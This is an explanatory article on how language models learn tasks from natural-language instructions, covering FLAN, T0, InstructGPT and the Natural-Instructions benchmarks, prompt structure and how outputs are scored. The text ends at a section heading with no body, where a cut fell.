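# Learning from Task Instructions: How Prompts Are Structured, How Well Language Models Generalise Across Tasks, and How Much Wording Matters

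## What does it mean for a model to learn a task from its instructions?

Instruction learning means getting a language model to perform a task by describing the task in plain language, with or without a few solved examples. The older practice in machine learning is to train a model on thousands of solved examples of the task. Research on instruction learning grew rapidly between 2020 and 2022, and today's chat assistants depend on it. A user types a request, and the model responds even though nobody trained it on that particular request.

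In a typical task from *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), the model is given a sentence and must write a question about how long an event in it lasts. The sentence must not contain the answer, so that answering takes common sense. The instructions include an example of a good question, "How long did Jack play basketball?", for the sentence "Jack played basketball after school, after which he was very tired." They also include an example of a bad question, which asks how long he did his homework when the sentence is "He spent two hours on his homework" and so already gives the answer. The model must then write a question for a new sentence, "Still, Preetam vows to marry Nandini if she meets him again."

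Most adults could write an acceptable question immediately. When Mishra and colleagues gave independent annotators 240 cases from 12 of their tasks, more than 96% of the answers were correct.

### Two ways to teach it

One way to teach a model this task is to pay people to write several thousand such questions and then train the model on the pairs of sentence and question. Each pair is an instance of the task. Weller, Lourie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from Task Descriptions* that the researchers have already written a description of the task for the annotators, but they discard it once the dataset is complete, and the model has to infer the task from the pairs alone. The next task needs a new dataset. The trained system can also generalise only to new instances of the task it was trained on, as Lou, Zhang and Yin (2024) note in their survey, *Large Language Model Instruction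 Following*.

The other way is to give the model the paragraph itself. This only makes sense for a model that can already process ordinary prose, such as a pretrained language model, which is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-3 are the most important ones in the early research. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller set of inputs and desired outputs, which changes its internal weights. With in-context examples, the user puts a few solved instances into the prompt, the text the model receives, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks at once, with each instance paired with its task's instruction, in the hope that the model will then follow instructions for tasks outside the training set.

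### The first attempts

Before instruction tuning, Efrat and Levy (2020), in *The Turking Test*, gave a pretrained model the same instructions that people get. The model was GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters. The test is named after Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform where researchers hire people for small paid jobs. Efrat and Levy took the guidelines that workers there had followed to create three well-known datasets, adapted them to plain text, and asked GPT-2 to do the same job. For the SNLI dataset, for instance, the job is to read a photo caption and write one sentence that is certainly true of the photo, one that might be true and one that is certainly false.

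GPT-2 produced a valid output 0.4% of the time for SNLI, 0.2% for SQuAD (writing questions about a Wikipedia paragraph), and 4.2% for NewsQA (writing questions about a news story). These scores are generous, because Efrat and Levy counted an output as valid if its opening part was valid, regardless of what followed, and reported results from whichever text-generation method worked best.

Much simpler instructions brought little improvement. When told to write the *n*th word of a sentence, GPT-2 was right 2% of the time, less than the 6.4% it would have scored by always answering "the". The errors fit its pretraining, which had taught it to continue text. In a sample of NewsQA outputs, 24% added more highlights to the news story, and 19% of the SNLI outputs added more instructions.

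Efrat and Levy still argued that instructions are the more powerful way to specify a task, because an instruction can include examples and can also explicitly rule out an output, which examples can only imply. That seems right about what an instruction can express, but a model may not use that information. The NewsQA guidelines banned "why" questions and most "how" questions, yet 49% of the sampled outputs contained at least one.

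Weller and colleagues tried training instead. Their dataset, ZEST, has 1,251 task descriptions phrased as questions, such as "Can I hike to a waterfall at this national park?", each paired with about twenty passages of text. They trained models on 538 of these tasks and tested them on 599 others. They also changed what counts as success. An average over all answers can look respectable even if the model does no single task reliably, so they counted the share of tasks on which the model reached a fixed standard. If μ_j is the model's score on task j, c_j the standard for that task and M the number of tasks, then

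competence = (1/M) × (number of tasks with μ_j ≥ c_j).

The score was F1, which combines precision (how much of the output is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the output contains). The best model, a T5 with 11 billion parameters, had a mean F1 of 56 but reached 90 on only 12% of the test tasks. A rough estimate for humans, based on one of the researchers answering 55 of the tasks, was that they would reach 90 on 42%.

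ZEST also contains altered descriptions. Some are paraphrases, while others change a word or so in a way that changes the task, for example from waterfalls to canyons. Weller and colleagues gave credit only if the model met the standard on both the original and the altered description. At the 90 level, it did so for 16% of the paraphrased tasks and 5% of those with a changed meaning. Both kinds had to meet the same double requirement, so the gap suggests that the model often missed small changes that mattered. All these figures are limited by the range of subjects: every task concerns US presidents, dog breeds or national parks, so the test tasks were new questions on familiar subjects.

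### Instruction tuning and unseen tasks

The following year several groups scaled this up. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used the term "instruction tuning" for how they trained FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter Google model. They took 62 existing datasets and wrote ten instruction templates for each, along the lines of "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?"

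Training one model on many tasks was not new. To test whether the instructions added anything, Wei and colleagues retrained the model without them, once on bare inputs and once with only the name of the task and dataset before each input. Both versions did substantially worse on tasks kept out of training. The bare-input comparison is a little unfair, because that model was given instructions for the first time in the test. The comparison using names is stronger evidence, because the researchers also tested that model with the kind of label it had trained on.

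Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, suggests that evolution equipped people to follow instructions, roughly as instruction tuning does for models. People can often perform a new task correctly on the first attempt after hearing it described, whereas macaques need many practice trials to learn even simple associations. This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and the parallel remains a hypothesis.

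The goal of all this training has a precise statement, which Mishra and colleagues supply. Write I_t for the instruction of task t, and X_t and Y_t for its inputs and correct outputs. In ordinary supervised learning the model learns a mapping M(x) = y from some instances of a task, and the test uses other instances of the same task. This is instance-level generalisation. For task-level or cross-task generalisation, the researcher divides the tasks themselves into two sets with no member in common, T_seen and T_unseen. Training uses instructions, inputs and outputs from T_seen. In the test, the model must produce

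M(I_t, x) = y, for (x, y) in (X_t, Y_t) and t in T_unseen.

The instruction I_t is now an input alongside x, and only the instruction identifies the task at test time. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) uses the same definition for Tk-Instruct, a T5-based model trained on a much larger collection of tasks. A task is "unseen" if the model was trained on no instances of it, even if I_t includes solved examples, as it may.

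The definition doesn't specify what makes two tasks different, so studies can differ in what they count as an unseen task. The collection of Mishra and colleagues treats writing questions about how long events last and writing questions about how often they happen as separate tasks, so a model can train on one and be tested on the other. Wei and colleagues used a stricter rule. They grouped their datasets into clusters by type of task, and counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had not trained on anything from any cluster that dataset belonged to.

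In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) also excluded four types of task from the training of their model T0, including natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They admit that grouping tasks this way is imperfect, since datasets labelled "commonsense" range from grade-school science to do-it-yourself advice. A result on unseen tasks therefore means little unless we know how different the test tasks were from the training tasks.

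A model may also have encountered a task during pretraining. Sanh and colleagues note that many web pages list trivia questions with their answers, which is the training data one would want for a question-answering task. They checked the pretraining text for data from their held-out tasks, but "unseen" in this literature normally refers only to the tuning stage. This is a greater concern for later models because the benchmarks have been public for years and may well be in the pretraining text.

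### Unseen tasks and new requests

Users of a chat assistant do not bring it tasks in this sense. They ask for a story about a bear at the beach, or for ideas on how to regain enthusiasm for a career, and there may be no second instance and no reference answer. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, therefore sort instruction-tuned models by what their makers wanted them to generalise to. Tk-Instruct, T0 and FLAN were trained on clearly separated tasks and tested on unseen ones. InstructGPT and Alpaca were trained on a wide variety of instructions (52,000 in Alpaca's case) with no clear boundaries between tasks, and tested on new requests of the kind users make.

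Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's own customers, and a team of about 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. Training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
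2. The model generated between four and nine responses to a prompt, and contractors ranked them. From rankings on 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer.
3. The researchers trained the fine-tuned model further by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's output as the score to maximise.

Contractors compared responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time.

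Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 training data, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to these versions in 78% and 79% of comparisons. They explain this partly by the content of the training data. Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. InstructGPT must also have benefited from training on prompts from the same source as the test. On the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, however, Tk-Instruct beats InstructGPT. Success on unseen tasks is therefore only weak evidence of success with user requests, and the reverse is also true.

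### Scoring the answers

Comparing responses by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers studying unseen tasks rely mostly on two automatic scores. Exact match is the share of outputs identical to an accepted answer. It works for classification, where the instruction lists the labels, such as "Yes" and "No", but not for question writing, where hardly any good output would match the reference word for word.

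ROUGE-L gives credit for overlap. It uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference is "How long did the meeting last" and the model's output is "How long was the meeting". The longest common subsequence is "How long the meeting", four words. Precision is 4/5, because the output has five words, and recall is 4/6, because the reference has six. Then

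F1 = 2 × (4/5 × 4/6) / (4/5 + 4/6) ≈ 0.73,

or 73 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Exact match gives the same output zero.

The score measures word overlap with the reference, not meaning. "How long did the war last" is the wrong question, yet it shares five of six words with the reference and scores 83. The opposite error occurs in the task about Preetam and Nandini, where the reference answer is "How long had they known each other?" A model that wrote "How long would the wedding take?" would have done what the definition requires, but would score 31.

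Wang and colleagues chose ROUGE-L anyway, because they needed one metric for a wide variety of tasks. In their checks, it correlated with accuracy at 0.97 across several models and types of classification task. Across several models, the overall ROUGE-L score also correlated at 0.998 with how often human judges rated a model's output at least as good as the reference. These are correlations between averages, so they support using ROUGE-L to rank models but are weak evidence that it scores any single answer correctly. Wang and colleagues also warn that a model can score well on rewriting and error-correction tasks by copying its input.

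ROUGE-L can be misleading for classification because labels can share words. If the right label is "Duplicates" and the model outputs "Not duplicates", the output scores 67 even though it is the opposite of the correct answer. This is one reason to prefer the practice of Kung and Peng, who report exact match for classification and ROUGE-L for the rest.

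## What does an instruction prompt contain?

In the formula M(I_t, x) = y, I_t stands for several pieces of text. A full instruction prompt has a title, a task definition, a label set for classification tasks, in-context examples and finally the test input. Many prompts leave out one or more of these.

### The parts of a classification prompt

One task in the collection of Wang and colleagues comes from COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. The model reads two sentences and has to label the second as the cause or the effect of the first. The prompt developed here follows that task, with new wording and new examples. Its test input is:

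> The power went out. Nina lit a candle.

The correct answer is "effect". If a language model receives only these two sentences, nothing in the input indicates a classification task, so the model will probably continue the story.

The title names the task in a few words, such as "Labelling causes and effects". Titles in Mishra and colleagues' collection average 8.3 tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models process. A model could infer the general kind of work from this example title, but not which of the two sentences to label, or whether to label both.

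The definition explains how to turn an input into an output. A first attempt might be:

> You will read two sentences about an event. Decide how the second sentence relates to the first.

The definition is usually the longest piece of prose in an instruction. It averages 65.5 tokens in Mishra and colleagues' collection and 56.6 words in Wang and colleagues'. This attempt at a definition is much shorter and leaves too much open. It specifies which sentence the answer is about, but "it happened later" would still be a valid answer.

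Adding the label set, "cause" and "effect", reduces the possible answers to two. It doesn't fix what they mean. Someone could take "cause" to mean that the first sentence is the cause, and would then get every answer wrong while using only permitted labels. The prompt therefore also needs label definitions:

> Answer "cause" if the second sentence explains why the first event happened. Answer "effect" if it describes a result of the first event.

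Label definitions matter most when the labels are arbitrary. In another task from Wang and colleagues, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another and answers "1" or "0", and only the definition connects "1" with "follows". By contrast, a task about chatbots lists 47 labels without defining them, and the list takes up most of the task's definition. The model must work out from the names alone what belongs under "DECIDER_BOT" or "HOW_TO_BASIC".

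Prompts can also capitalise labels inconsistently. In one task from Mishra and colleagues, the model decides whether the answer to a question is a span of text, a number or a date. The definition gives the labels in lower case, as "span", "number" and "date", but the expected output for the sample test input is "Number". A model that copied the label from the definition would fail any case-sensitive comparison.

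In-context examples can show such details of format. A positive example for the cause-and-effect task might pair "Tom took off his coat. The room was hot." with the output "cause". A model can infer from this that the answer is one lower-case word with no full stop.

Examples can also show a standard that the definition leaves out. In a grammar-correction task from Wang and colleagues, the definition is only an instruction to correct an English sentence. One negative example has the input "This way is the way to go" and the output "This way may be the way to go". According to the explanation, the sentence should have been shortened to "this is the way to go". The input is clumsy but arguably grammatical, so without the example few people would guess that it needed correcting.

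Instructions in Mishra and colleagues' collection have an average of 4.9 positive and 2.2 negative examples, while those in Wang and colleagues' collection have 2.8 and 2.4. An example's length depends mainly on its input, which may be one sentence or a long passage.

The test input comes last in the prompts of both collections. It has the same form as the example inputs, but is given without an output. It can be as short as the word analogy "cut : knife. wash : ?" or as long as a news article, and it often contains labels such as "Passage" and "Question". The prompt also needs a marker to show where the examples end and the test input begins.

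In the format of Wang and colleagues, the complete prompt looks like this:

```
Definition: You will read two sentences about an event.
Answer "cause" if the second sentence explains why the
first event happened. Answer "effect" if it describes a
result of the first event.

An instruction prompt can contain positive examples, each with an input, the correct output and an explanation. In one example, the input is "Tom took off his coat. The room was hot." and the output is "cause". The explanation is "Tom took off his coat because of the heat."

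An instruction prompt can contain a negative example, which gives an input, an incorrect output and an explanation of the error. In one such example, the input is "The glass fell on the floor. It broke." and the output is "cause". The explanation is that the glass broke because it fell, so the answer should be "effect".

Now complete the following example-
  input: The power went out. Nina lit a candle.
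  output:
```

The text stops after "output:", so the natural continuation is the answer. The title has disappeared, because this format has no place for one.

### Tasks without a label set

This becomes a generation task if the input is only "The power went out" and the model must write a sentence describing a likely effect. "Nina lit a candle" is now one of thousands of correct answers, too many to list, so the definition has to describe what makes an answer acceptable.

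Some definitions do this in great detail. In one task from Mishra and colleagues, the model gets a fill-in-the-blank question about two people and must change a word or so to switch the answer from one person to the other. The new question must have 15 to 30 words, share at least 70% of its words with the old one and contain exactly one blank. Other definitions set a standard for content. In a task from Wang and colleagues, the model turns a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence containing all of them. The definition doesn't explicitly forbid adding facts, but a negative example shows that doing so is wrong. Its output is marked as incorrect because it calls a coffee shop Colombian and places it in Boston, and neither fact is in the table.

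Even a clear definition may not match the answers that count as correct. Under the definition of a keyword task in the same collection, the model must give a noun phrase that best describes the focus or contribution of a medical paper. For an abstract about antidepressant overdoses, the accepted outputs include "California", "Female" and "Human". A model could get full marks for an answer that plainly violates the instruction.

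Whether a task counts as classification or generation depends partly on how it is written. Winogrande contains questions such as which object is too large if a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase. Mishra and colleagues have the model write out the object, and they categorise the task as answer generation. The options change with every instance, so there is no fixed label set. Wang and colleagues have a version that lists the two options as (A) and (B) in the input and has the model answer with a letter. This makes it a classification task with the labels "A" and "B", although the questions are of the same kind.

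### The two instruction schemas

An instruction schema is the fixed set of fields into which a benchmark sorts the contents of every instruction. Mishra and colleagues needed one because their material came from guidelines that different researchers had written for paid annotators, each in their own way. Their dataset, Natural-Instructions, uses nine kinds of field:

| Field | What it contains | Average |
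|---|---|---|
| Title | The task and the skill it involves | 8.3 tokens |
| Prompt | A one-sentence command that leads into the input | 12.6 tokens |
| Definition | The main, detailed instructions | 65.5 tokens |
| Things to avoid | Outputs that are not acceptable | 24.1 tokens |
| Emphasis and caution | Points that the original guidelines highlighted, and warnings | 45.0 tokens |
| Positive examples | Inputs with correct outputs | 4.9 per task |
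| Negative examples | Inputs with outputs to avoid | 2.2 per task |
| Reason | Why an example is positive or negative | 24.9 tokens |
| Suggestion | How to repair a negative example | 19.6 tokens |

"Prompt" here means a single sentence, such as "Ask a question on 'event duration' based on the provided sentence", rather than the usual sense of the whole text that the model receives. Some fields may be empty. For example, the task about spans, numbers and dates has nothing under "things to avoid" or "emphasis and caution".

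For Super-NaturalInstructions, Wang and colleagues cut the schema to a definition, positive examples and negative examples, with a short explanation for each example, to make data collection easier. The new definition combines the old definition, things to avoid, and emphasis and caution. They dropped the title and the prompt because the definition usually gives the same information. The explanation of a negative example sometimes serves the purpose of the old suggestion, as in the grammar task, where it includes the corrected sentence.

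This merger affects comparisons of length. Wang and colleagues report that definitions in the older dataset average 134.4 words, more than twice the 56.6 in their own, but Mishra and colleagues report only 65.5 tokens for the older dataset. The larger figure probably covers all three merged fields, whose averages add up to 134.6 tokens. If so, the newer instructions contain less than half as much prose as the older ones, but the "definition" field is only slightly shorter.

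Neither schema has a field for the label set. In classification tasks, the labels are given in a sentence of the definition, and in the older schema they sometimes appear again in the prompt. This makes it harder for researchers to measure what the label set contributes, because someone has to find the labels in the prose, whereas a program could delete a separate field. The older schema made this easier for warnings, which Mishra and colleagues could remove while keeping the rest of the definition.

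### Joining the fields into one string

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, so the fields have to become one text. Mishra and colleagues write this step as a function, enc(I_t, x), which takes the instruction and the test input and returns a string. The model then maps that string to the output:

M(enc(I_t, x)) = y.

The simplest version has no instruction and consists of the word "input", the test input and the word "output", in that order. The full version puts labelled fields in front of this. In Mishra and colleagues' figure of the full version, the order is prompt, definition, things to avoid, emphasis and caution, negative examples, positive examples and test input. Each example includes an input, an output and a reason. Their appendix puts the definition before the prompt.

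The schema includes the title and the suggestion, but neither version of the string does. So the results that Mishra and colleagues report for "full instructions" come from a model that received neither field, and their experiments can't show whether a title helps.

The number of examples in the string also varies, because Mishra and colleagues add as many as fit within the model's input limit. In one comparison that left out the negative examples, the encoded instructions averaged 950 tokens, compared with about 2,500 for the original annotator guidelines. The four prose fields together average about 147 tokens across the dataset, so most of a typical prompt must consist of examples and the test input.

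Wang and colleagues use the template shown above for the cause-and-effect task. The definition comes first, then the positive examples, then the negative ones, which reverses the older order. The line "Now complete the following example" does roughly what the discarded prompt field did, but it is the same for every task. By default, Tk-Instruct gets only the definition and two positive examples, the combination that Wang and colleagues found most effective.

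Lou and colleagues call this general method "flatten-and-concatenation". They warn that a model processing one long string tends to miss details that people would notice, such as a negation, a warning or a limit on the form of the output. The schema keeps such details in separate fields, but the string marks them only with a few words, such as "Things to Avoid". Even the separators and spacing can change a model's score.

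### Short templates, and many of them

Other researchers went for variety over completeness. A template is a short text with gaps, and a program fills the gaps from each instance of a dataset. Bach, Sanh and colleagues (2022), in *PromptSource*, describe a shared tool for writing such templates. For a dataset in which the model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, one template is:

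> If {premise} is true, is it also true that {hypothesis}?

A second template produces the target, the text that the model should generate. In one example from Sanh, Webson and colleagues, the target is "yes" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "maybe" if it leaves the hypothesis open, and "no" if it contradicts the hypothesis.

Here the label set does have its own field, called "Answer choices", but that field is for the software. Its contents reach the model only if the writer also puts them into the template. The template above doesn't include them, and a person answering it might well write "not necessarily" instead of "maybe". Evaluation can avoid this problem by comparing only the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers. Bach and colleagues observed in early experiments that prompts without the valid answers tended to do worse, and they encouraged writers to include them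 in some templates.

Wei and colleagues dealt with the same problem in FLAN by adding the word OPTIONS and a list of the allowed answers to the end of every classification prompt. They explain that comparing probabilities isn't enough because a model may divide its probability among many ways of agreeing, such as "yes", "yeah" and "correct". The word "yes" can then have a lower probability than "no", even if agreement is more probable overall. The list shows the model which wordings are allowed.

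The main difference from Natural-Instructions is the number of templates per dataset. Wei and colleagues wrote ten for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task, so the model might have to write a film review instead of judging one. The PromptSource collection had 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets when Sanh, Webson and colleagues used it, an average of 11.7 per dataset. They encouraged contributors to write in their own style because they wanted a model that could handle different wordings and thought it was still unclear what makes a prompt effective. Super-NaturalInstructions, by contrast, has one instruction for each of its 1,616 tasks.

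Templates are much shorter than definitions. Wang and colleagues count an average of 24.8 words in PromptSource and 8.2 in FLAN, against 56.6 in their own dataset. Short templates may be enough for a familiar task, but they leave out less familiar requirements. Mishra and colleagues compare instructions for DROP, a dataset of questions that often require arithmetic or counting. Their own version specifies a date format and limits each span of text to five words. The PromptSource version contains only the passage, the question and a request for help finding the answer, so a model could follow it and still write a date in the wrong format.

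The same comparison shows that two instructions for one dataset may describe different tasks. For CosmosQA, a set of commonsense questions about short texts, the task in Natural-Instructions is to write an answer in uncommon language, while the task in PromptSource is to choose the best of several options. When the tasks differ like this, scores on the same dataset aren't comparable.

The two styles also differ in where the instruction goes when there are examples. Natural-Instructions puts it once at the top. FLAN repeats it with every example, giving instruct(x_1), y_1, instruct(x_2), y_2 and so on, up to instruct(x) for the test input, where instruct(x) is the filled-in template. Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*, combine both placements. In one of their prompts, a task instruction at the top lists six emotions, four solved examples follow,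 and the question "Which emotion is expressed in this tweet?" comes after every tweet. They call the repeated question an inline instruction and treat it as a separate component, alongside the task instruction, the example inputs and the example labels.

### Cloze and entailment forms

Some prompts do not describe their task. Lou and colleagues divide instructions into three types according to what the writer combines with a template. The cause-and-effect task can be written as any of the three.

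The first, which Lou and colleagues call "NLI-oriented" instructions, combines the template with a label and relies on a model trained for natural language inference. The writer turns each label into a statement, and the model estimates whether the statement follows from the text. For "The power went out. Nina lit a candle", the statement for "effect" is "Nina lit a candle because the power went out", and the one for "cause" is "The power went out because Nina lit a candle". The statement with the higher score determines the label. This method preserves the meaning of the labels, which older classifiers had reduced to index numbers, and uses the large existing inference datasets. However, it only works for classification, and the chatbot task would need 47 statements per input.

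In a cloze prompt, the writer combines a template with the input and leaves a blank:

> The power went out, ___ Nina lit a candle.

The answer is "effect" if the model assigns the highest probability to "so", and "cause" if it assigns the highest probability to "because". The rule that converts words into labels is called a verbalizer. Filling the blank resembles pretraining, so the method can work without further training. Lou and colleagues classify both these prompts and short phrases placed before an input as "LLM-oriented".

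The third type is the "human-oriented" instruction, a readable description of the task with optional examples, as in Natural-Instructions. It can cover almost any text task and needs no verbalizer, but it is harder for a model to use without instruction tuning, as GPT-2's results on annotator guidelines showed.

Lou and colleagues consider LLM-oriented prompts unfriendly to users, because the wording that suits a model best may be incoherent to a person. They also consider these prompts too brief for complicated tasks. The first objection is fair for prompts found by automatic search, but it doesn't apply to PromptSource, whose guidelines require that a non-specialist adult can understand the task. The second applies to most short templates. In the published version of their survey, Lou and colleagues concede that the three types overlap.

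### Prompts for current chat models

Developers who build on today's chat models write human-oriented instructions, but they divide them among messages. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide that covers the company's GPT-6 Astra model, distinguishes developer messages, which contain the application's rules, from user messages, which contain what the end user types. It likens them to a function and its arguments in programming. This division is close to the one between I_t and x, but it adds a rule that the developer's instructions take priority over the user's. A benchmark prompt doesn't need such a rule, because its test input isn't supposed to contain competing instructions.

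The guide recommends four sections for a developer message: identity, instructions, examples and context. Identity covers the assistant's purpose and style, and is closest to the old title. Context is for material such as private documents, for which the benchmark schemas have no field. The sample prompt for classifying product reviews would otherwise fit easily into Super-NaturalInstructions. Its labels, "Positive", "Negative" and "Neutral", are again part of the instructions, and it has three solved examples. It doesn't define the labels, so the examples have to show what they mean. One review labelled "Neutral" calls the battery life okay and the ear pads cheap. A model can learn from this that "Neutral" includes mixed reviews, which the instructions don't mention.

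Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's 2026 Claude models, similarly separates the system prompt from user messages. It advises developers to put instructions, examples and input between named tags, which serve the same purpose as "Definition:" and "input:" in the older templates. For classification, it recommends listing the valid labels as fixed values in a separate field of the request, outside the prose.

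Some of this advice departs from Natural-Instructions. Anthropic recommends describing the response format the model should use instead of the one it shouldn't, whereas the older schema has a field for things to avoid. Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for a rule, whereas the older schema gives reasons only for examples. A developer who doesn't want ellipses, for instance, should explain that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them.

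The messages still end up as one sequence. OpenAI's openai-harmony package converts system, developer and user messages into a single list of tokens, much as enc(I_t, x) joined the fields of a schema. The parts have no agreed order. OpenAI suggests placing context near the end of a developer message, while Anthropic recommends putting long documents at the top, above the instructions and examples. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a developer message can come before the input, but text in the separate "instructions" field now goes after it.

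## How were Natural-Instructions and Super-NaturalInstructions built, and what do they test?

Testing a model on unseen tasks requires many tasks, each with an instruction that people can follow and enough instances to score the model on. Two overlapping groups of researchers built such collections: Natural-Instructions in 2021 and Super-NaturalInstructions in 2022. The second has about 26 times as many tasks as the first.

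### From annotator guidelines to 61 tasks

Mishra and colleagues started from datasets that other researchers had paid people to create. They asked for the annotator guidelines and raw data, and got both for nine datasets: CosmosQA, DROP, Essential-Terms, MC-TACO, MultiRC, QASC, Quoref, ROPES and Winogrande. Most of these are question-answering datasets. The guidelines had to define the work completely because they were written before the data existed, whereas people writing the PromptSource and FLAN templates could already see the finished datasets.

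Guidelines for annotators usually describe several steps. Mishra and colleagues turned these into standalone tasks, leaving out any step that involved a model. QASC, a dataset of science questions that require combining two facts, became seven tasks. The table traces an invented example, the fact "Magnets attract iron", through all seven.

| Task | Category | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Give a topic for a related fact | Minimal text modification | iron |
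| Write a related fact | Minimal text modification | Some nails contain iron. |
| Combine the two facts | Minimal text modification | Magnets attract some nails. |
| Find the words the facts share | Verification | iron |
| Write a question about a fact | Question generation | What attracts some nails? |
| Answer the question | Answer generation | magnets |
| Write a wrong answer | Incorrect answer generation | glass |

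A conventional benchmark would probably use only the question answering.

Natural-Instructions has 61 tasks and 193,000 instances. Sixteen of the tasks involve answer generation, 13 question generation, 12 classification, 10 minimal text modification, 8 incorrect answer generation and 2 verification. Nearly half the tasks come from two datasets, which makes the collection less varied than it may appear. MC-TACO, a dataset about time, supplies 19, because its annotators wrote questions, right answers and wrong answers for each of five aspects of time, such as duration and frequency. MultiRC supplies another 11.

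Preparing one task took 6 to 34 hours, and extracting the instances from the raw annotations was usually the slowest step. Mishra and colleagues edited the instructions given to the datasets' original annotators, fixing typos and ambiguities, cutting repetition, and adding missing explanations and negative examples (QASC's guidelines had none). An annotator then checked the results with the datasets' creators over about three rounds of revision.

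The earlier human check, with over 96% accuracy, is good evidence that people can follow the edited instructions. However, it used the same 12 tasks that Mishra and colleagues used to test models, and they had excluded tasks without a fairly reliable automatic score from that set. People might do worse on the more open-ended tasks.

### Four ways of holding tasks back

Mishra and colleagues divided the 61 tasks into training and test tasks in four ways:

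- The random split takes two tasks from each category for testing, which gives 12 test tasks and 49 training tasks.
- Leaving out a category means, for example, training on no question-generation task and testing on those tasks.
- Leaving out a dataset means, for example, training on nothing from QASC and testing on its tasks.
- Leaving out a task means, for example, training on everything except QASC question writing.

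The last split is the most lenient. A model that has to write QASC questions may have trained on answering QASC questions, so it has already seen many examples of such questions. The random split allows the same kind of leak. Leaving out the dataset prevents it, but the model still trains on question writing from other datasets. Leaving out the category removes those question-writing tasks but keeps other tasks built on the same texts, so none of the four splits excludes both kinds of overlap.

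The random split also leaves one category, verification, without any training tasks. Its only two tasks are both in the test set, so for verification the random split is equivalent to a leave-one-category split.

### Scaling up to 1,616 tasks

Each task took up to 34 hours to build this way, so a small team could not have built a much larger collection. Wang and colleagues instead put out a public call for tasks and collected them through GitHub, a site for sharing code. The 88 contributors included students at Arizona State University who took part as a class project. Contributors could adapt existing datasets, use intermediate steps from annotation projects, or invent synthetic tasks, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Wang and colleagues encouraged them to reuse the original annotator instructions where these existed.

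The result has 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, with about 5 million instances. Each task has at most 6,500 instances, so that a few huge datasets don't dominate. Quality control had three stages:

1. An automatic test checked that a submitted file had the required fields, no duplicate instances and no heavily imbalanced labels.
2. One or two other contributors reviewed the task. They had to confirm that an average speaker of the language could solve it from the instruction. A submission typically went through four to six rounds over several days.
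3. Three crowdworkers per task reported typos, unclear wording and other problems, and one of the researchers revised the instruction accordingly.

The third stage covered only English tasks, because Wang and colleagues found it hard to recruit good crowdworkers in other languages. The other 576 tasks, more than a third of the collection, skipped it. Some mistakes also remained in the English tasks. The definition of a cause-and-effect task begins "In this task your given two statements", and a negative example about digging with a shovel has an explanation about cutting with a knife. A person would hardly notice these mistakes, which are minor compared with the keyword task whose accepted answers contradict its definition.

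### The test tasks

Wang and colleagues chose 12 whole categories by hand for testing. These contain 154 tasks, 119 in English and 35 in other languages. The tasks on the published list divide by the language of their source datasets as follows.

| Category | What the model must do | English | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 24 | 3 |
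| Title generation | Write a title for a text | 18 | 1 |
| Coreference resolution | Work out what a pronoun or blank refers to | 14 | 0 |
| Answerability classification | Decide whether a question is answerable from a text | 13 | 1 |
| Question rewriting | Rewrite a question as instructed | 11 | 0 |
| Data to text | Turn structured facts into sentences | 9 | 0 |
| Word analogy | Complete an analogy | 8 | 0 |
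| Cause-effect classification | Label a sentence as cause or effect | 7 | 30 |
| Dialogue act recognition | Classify part of a conversation | 7 | 0 |
| Keyword tagging | Give keywords for a text | 5 | 0 |
| Overlap extraction | Find what several sentences share | 2 | 0 |
| Grammar error correction | Correct a sentence | 1 | 0 |

The number of tasks per category varies widely. A model's result on grammar correction depends on a single task, while textual entailment makes up a fifth of the English tasks. The non-English test is even narrower, since the answer in 30 of its 35 tasks is the label "cause" or "effect". A high score there shows that a model can do one kind of classification in many languages, but gives very little evidence about how well it does other tasks in those languages.

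Each test task has at most 100 instances, for a total of 15,310. With 100 instances, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so scores on single tasks are imprecise. The average over 119 tasks is much more precise.

Wang and colleagues then removed every training task that shared a source dataset with any test task. For instance, two of the seven QASC tasks are test tasks, so the other five can't be used for training. This left 757 training tasks for the English test and 1,271 for the non-English test. The benchmark therefore combines two of the older splits, because the model has trained on neither the category nor the source dataset of any test task.

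This is a stricter test, but it depends on how people label the tasks, because a training task could closely resemble a test task and still have a different label. In the 2021 collection, finding the words two facts share was labelled "verification", and giving a topic word was labelled "minimal text modification". In the 2022 collection, the same tasks are labelled "overlap extraction" and "keyword tagging".

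### One score for every task

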